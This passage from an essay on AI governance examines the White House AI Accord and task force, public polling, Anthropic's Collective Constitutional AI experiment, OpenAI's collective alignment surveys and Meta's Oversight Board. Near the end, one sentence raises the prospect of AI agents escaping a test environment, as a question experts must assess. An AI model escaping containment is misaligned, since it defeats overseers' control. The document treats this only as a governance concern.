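The outcome so far fits this prediction only in part. Companies can still set their own standards, and the Accord may also make it easier for them to coordinate. They had complained that competition law kept them from coordinating on safety, and Austin interprets the White House's approval of their regular meetings as a "soft antitrust waiver". Such a waiver would mainly benefit the companies at the meetings. But the absence of binding federal rules helps every developer, including those that did not sign. Ferguson's agency is also investigating several signatories, which is against their interests.

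In Austin's view, the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and threaten to prosecute the rest. Shortly before the Accord, Trump had warned companies that he might use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against them if they tried to slow AI development. If two developers agreed to delay a dangerous kind of model, the public might benefit, but the developers could not be sure the government would tolerate the agreement. The threat makes it harder for companies to provide this public good.

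The task force's small membership may not have caused any of this. Trump opposed AI regulation before he created the task force, and he could choose people who agreed with him. The 2024 board included civil society and still produced only voluntary responsibilities, which also weakens the case for blaming the membership. Neither body could bind a company, so different members would have had little power to change the outcome.

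The report due in February will be a better test of the prediction that the task force serves mainly the companies. A legal duty to notify the government of breaches would cost developers money and embarrass them, but it would give officials a chance to protect other people. If the task force recommends such a duty, that will count against the prediction.

### Speed and accountability

Before the companies signed the Accord, Tom Wheeler argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that self-policing was not enough. Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, wants to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. Austin mainly objects that a few executives and officials make the decisions in private meetings. She argues that any system for governing AI should at least be representative, transparent and accountable.

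She cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63 per cent wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In another poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. These large majorities don't settle how strict the rules should be. Someone worried about electricity bills could support the pause only because it would stop data centre construction, and people may like safety standards less once they learn what a particular standard would cost.

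The administration responds that delay is also dangerous. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. He argued that falling behind would increase the risks from foreign adversaries, while being first would help the United States deal with them. Bessent said in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report* that the people at the AI companies had to accept responsibility.

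A small group can act faster. The companies went from a dinner conversation to a signed Accord in about a week, whereas the European standards committees missed their 2025 deadline. Trump also has an electoral mandate that the companies and campaign groups lack, and voters can vote against his party if they dislike the result. But they have to judge AI policy together with everything else the government does, just as they have to judge electricity regulation together with a governor's other policies when the governor appoints the regulator.

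Competition with China is a reason to be careful about rules that slow American developers, but a weaker reason to keep consumer groups off the task force, since a few more members need not delay a 120-day study or anyone's research. The administration could reasonably fear that consumer groups would vote for slower development, but then it would be objecting to their views rather than to any delay from including them.

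## Votes by the public and by outside panels at AI companies

Some of the companies that signed the Accord had already involved outsiders in certain decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI each asked about a thousand members of the public how their models should behave. Meta set up a much smaller panel of experts who can overrule the company, but only on what people may post.

### Writing a constitution by vote

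Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles. During training, a model compares two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices shape how it later responds. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested whether the public could supply the principles.

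The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. On Polis, an online platform, participants could agree, disagree or pass on short statements about how an AI chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

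To choose among these, the researchers used the voting patterns to sort participants into two groups with different opinions. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did. Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second. If 90 per cent of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.81. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one agree, it scores only 0.57, although 83 per cent of all participants support it. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would pass.

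Either group could block a statement if fewer than about 72 per cent of its members agreed with it. This test is much stricter than the kind of majority rule that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes. It made it hard for one group to write principles at the other's expense, but it could also have kept out a protection that a few people badly needed if too few members of either group agreed with it.

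The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on being accessible to people with disabilities.

### What the public's principles changed

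Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

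The public's principles therefore did not measurably reduce the model's ability. Bias related to disability fell the most, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, although researchers have criticised bias tests of this kind for missing much of the harm they are meant to capture.

People also compared the two models for harmlessness. One model scored 22 points higher, enough to win about 53 per cent of comparisons, but the paper's table and text label the scores differently, so it is unclear which model people found safer.

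Some answers changed in ways that matched the new principles. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained why it was real, while the other refused to answer. But a vote on a model's principles is less useful if nobody can check whether the model follows them, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on such constitutions, noted that researchers had yet to investigate whether a model follows each particular principle.

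### What the voters did not decide

The participants voted on the content of the constitution, but the researchers decided almost everything else, including the question, the opening statements, the scoring rule and the cut-off. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they expected training to work better that way. With a target of 50 ideas, the same votes would have produced a different constitution.

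The organisers also removed suggestions that a constitution could not put into practice, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This was reasonable for a training experiment, but it meant participants could not ask Anthropic to build anything new. In the terms of section 2, participants could propose single sentences, but the organisers kept the proposal power over the whole document.

Participants also did not have to choose between principles. Someone could vote both for an AI that was as helpful as possible and for one that never caused harm, leaving the model to resolve conflicts between the two. This may be one reason participants agreed so much. They also paid nothing for what they voted for, unlike the Victorian ratepayers in section 3.

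Anthropic decided what to do with the results and could have ignored the whole vote. The public still had influence, because Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting the rights of people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which sets out rules for how its models should behave. In February 2025, the company said it had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, it published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world in *Collective alignment* (2025).

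LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news digest, put participants' agreement with the Model Spec at 80 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the cases people were asked about. Agreement would probably have been lower if OpenAI had included more disputes over political content and fewer requests for cooking advice.

Where people disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI turned their objections into proposals. It adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also released the data, so outsiders can look for objections it passed over. The survey was more international than Anthropic's experiment, and it changed rules for models that people actually use. But participants could only give their views, since OpenAI wrote the proposals and decided which to accept.

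### A company that promised to obey a vote

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to follow these results. From 2009, Facebook, now part of Meta, let users vote on changes to its terms, and the result was binding if at least 30 per cent of active users took part.

In December 2012, Facebook asked users whether to abolish its system of user votes. About 88 per cent of those who voted wanted to keep it. But the result was binding only if about 300 million people voted, and only about 670,000 of roughly a billion users did. Facebook treated the result as advice and ended the votes.

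Facebook had a reason to set a quorum, since 670,000 voters may not represent a billion users. But the quorum was so high that users were unlikely ever to overrule the company. A random sample like Anthropic's avoids this problem, since a company could promise to follow the decision of 1,000 fairly selected people.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about posts on its platforms. The Oversight Board (2026) describes itself as 20 experts from various countries and political, cultural and professional backgrounds. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta. It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but need not adopt.

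In 2023, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then the prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

Meta picked the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board and then chose the other early members with them. Since then, the Board has selected its own new members, and the trustees who manage its money formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling that Meta dislikes. This protects members better than the California proposal in section 9, which would have let the governor dismiss most members of the AI board at any time.

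Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. Carozza, a Board co-chair, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had secured the Board's work through 2028. According to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, the company added $13 million after considering whether to abandon the project. It had initially contributed $130 million. Meta can't punish the Board for a ruling by taking back money, but members know that the Board will eventually need more.

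### How often Meta takes the advice

*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by December 2025. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports the Board's own figure, that Meta agreed to at least some changes in response to 75 per cent of recommendations. Social Media Today, less carefully, reports that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of them. If the Board asked for three changes and Meta made only the easiest one, that recommendation would presumably count toward the 75 per cent.

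The Board has had some effect on how Meta handles AI. Meta overhauled its labels for AI-generated content after the Board criticised its rules on manipulated media (Thubron, *Oversight Board urges Meta to toughen rules on AI-generated content and deepfakes*). But in September 2026 the Board still considered the rules inadequate (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

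After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well it protects elections. In October 2026, the Board complained that Meta still had not done so adequately, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*.

Meta has also made its biggest changes without the Board. In January 2025, it announced the end of its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and looser rules on posts. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that the Board had no input, and that a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and other groups urged its members to resign together. Their resignation would have embarrassed Meta, but it would hardly have endangered the business the way OpenAI's employees did when they threatened to quit in 2023.

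### The Board's advice to AI companies

Meta's Oversight Board wanted to work with other companies, but Meta had so far declined to move forward, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. In July 2026, the Board nonetheless published a study of ten AI models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were more likely to advise users against protesting when the government in question restricted speech, even though the requests came from Australia, where those restrictions did not apply. The Board has no formal way to make the other companies respond, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out.

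On 1 October 2026, two days after the White House Accord, the Oversight Board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the letter argued that an oversight body needs a diverse membership, must not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees.

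Two Board members had given more detail in July in *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, published by Tech Policy Press. They wanted such a body to make binding decisions, have protected funding, control its own membership, apply standards from outside the company and publish its rulings. They praised Anthropic for going further than many of its peers and mentioned its trust, although the trust cannot make binding decisions about a model.

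The Accord's board committees would meet few of these conditions, because they belong to the companies they check. The Oversight Board meets more of them, but its history shows a risk with the first condition, since its decisions bind Meta only on the subjects that Meta chose.

### Comparing the two

| | Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The company or its research partners | The Board, from cases that users and Meta send it |
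| Who takes part | About 1,000 people each time | 20 experts |
| What binds the company | Nothing | Rulings on individual posts |
| Power to delay an unsafe model | None | None |

Exercises that consult the public represent ordinary people better than Meta's Oversight Board does, at least within the population they sample. The Board has more power, partly because it can bind Meta and chooses which cases to hear. A company that surveys the public can leave out an awkward subject, but Meta can't stop the Board from taking up an awkward post that a user has appealed.

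Neither the public votes nor the outside panels can change a costly safety decision. Restoring or removing a single post costs Meta almost nothing, which may be why it agreed to be bound by its Oversight Board. If a panel could instead delay a new model for three months, and each month cost the company $500 million, one ruling would cost $1.5 billion. That is more than 100 times the $13 million that Meta added to the Board's funding. Few companies would agree to that, so we can learn little from the Board's record about whether they would obey a panel with power over releases.

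### Whether ordinary people know enough

Most people can't judge whether a test for dangerous hacking ability is any good. Huang and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem in their pilots, where people unfamiliar with generative AI gave poor answers even after the researchers tried to explain it. The main experiment therefore screened such people out. This may have excluded a large part of the public, since only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023.

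Deliberative forums offer a partial answer. Organisers select people at random, give them balanced information and time with experts, and ask for their views before and after they discuss the subject in small groups. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas held such forums with customers about where the state's future power should come from. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent, and the companies later invested in wind power.

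The customers had learned about a technical subject and accepted a cost to themselves. The participants in Anthropic's experiment never had to consider such a cost. But agreeing to a higher bill in a discussion is easier than paying it, and the organisers' choice of experts and reading material can influence the result.

Meta and Stanford University held a forum on AI chatbots in 2023, with about 1,500 people from four countries. Participants considered, for example, whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to improve its answers. People can form a sensible view on that in a weekend, but they would need much longer to assess a company's evidence that its AI agents can't escape from a test environment.

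*Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public agree on objectives and experts write the rules to achieve them. For a dangerous model, a public forum could decide how much risk of a serious accident is worth taking for earlier access, and engineers could then estimate whether the model stays below that limit. The engineers would still have a great deal of power, because a low estimate would allow the model's release without any change to the public's limit.
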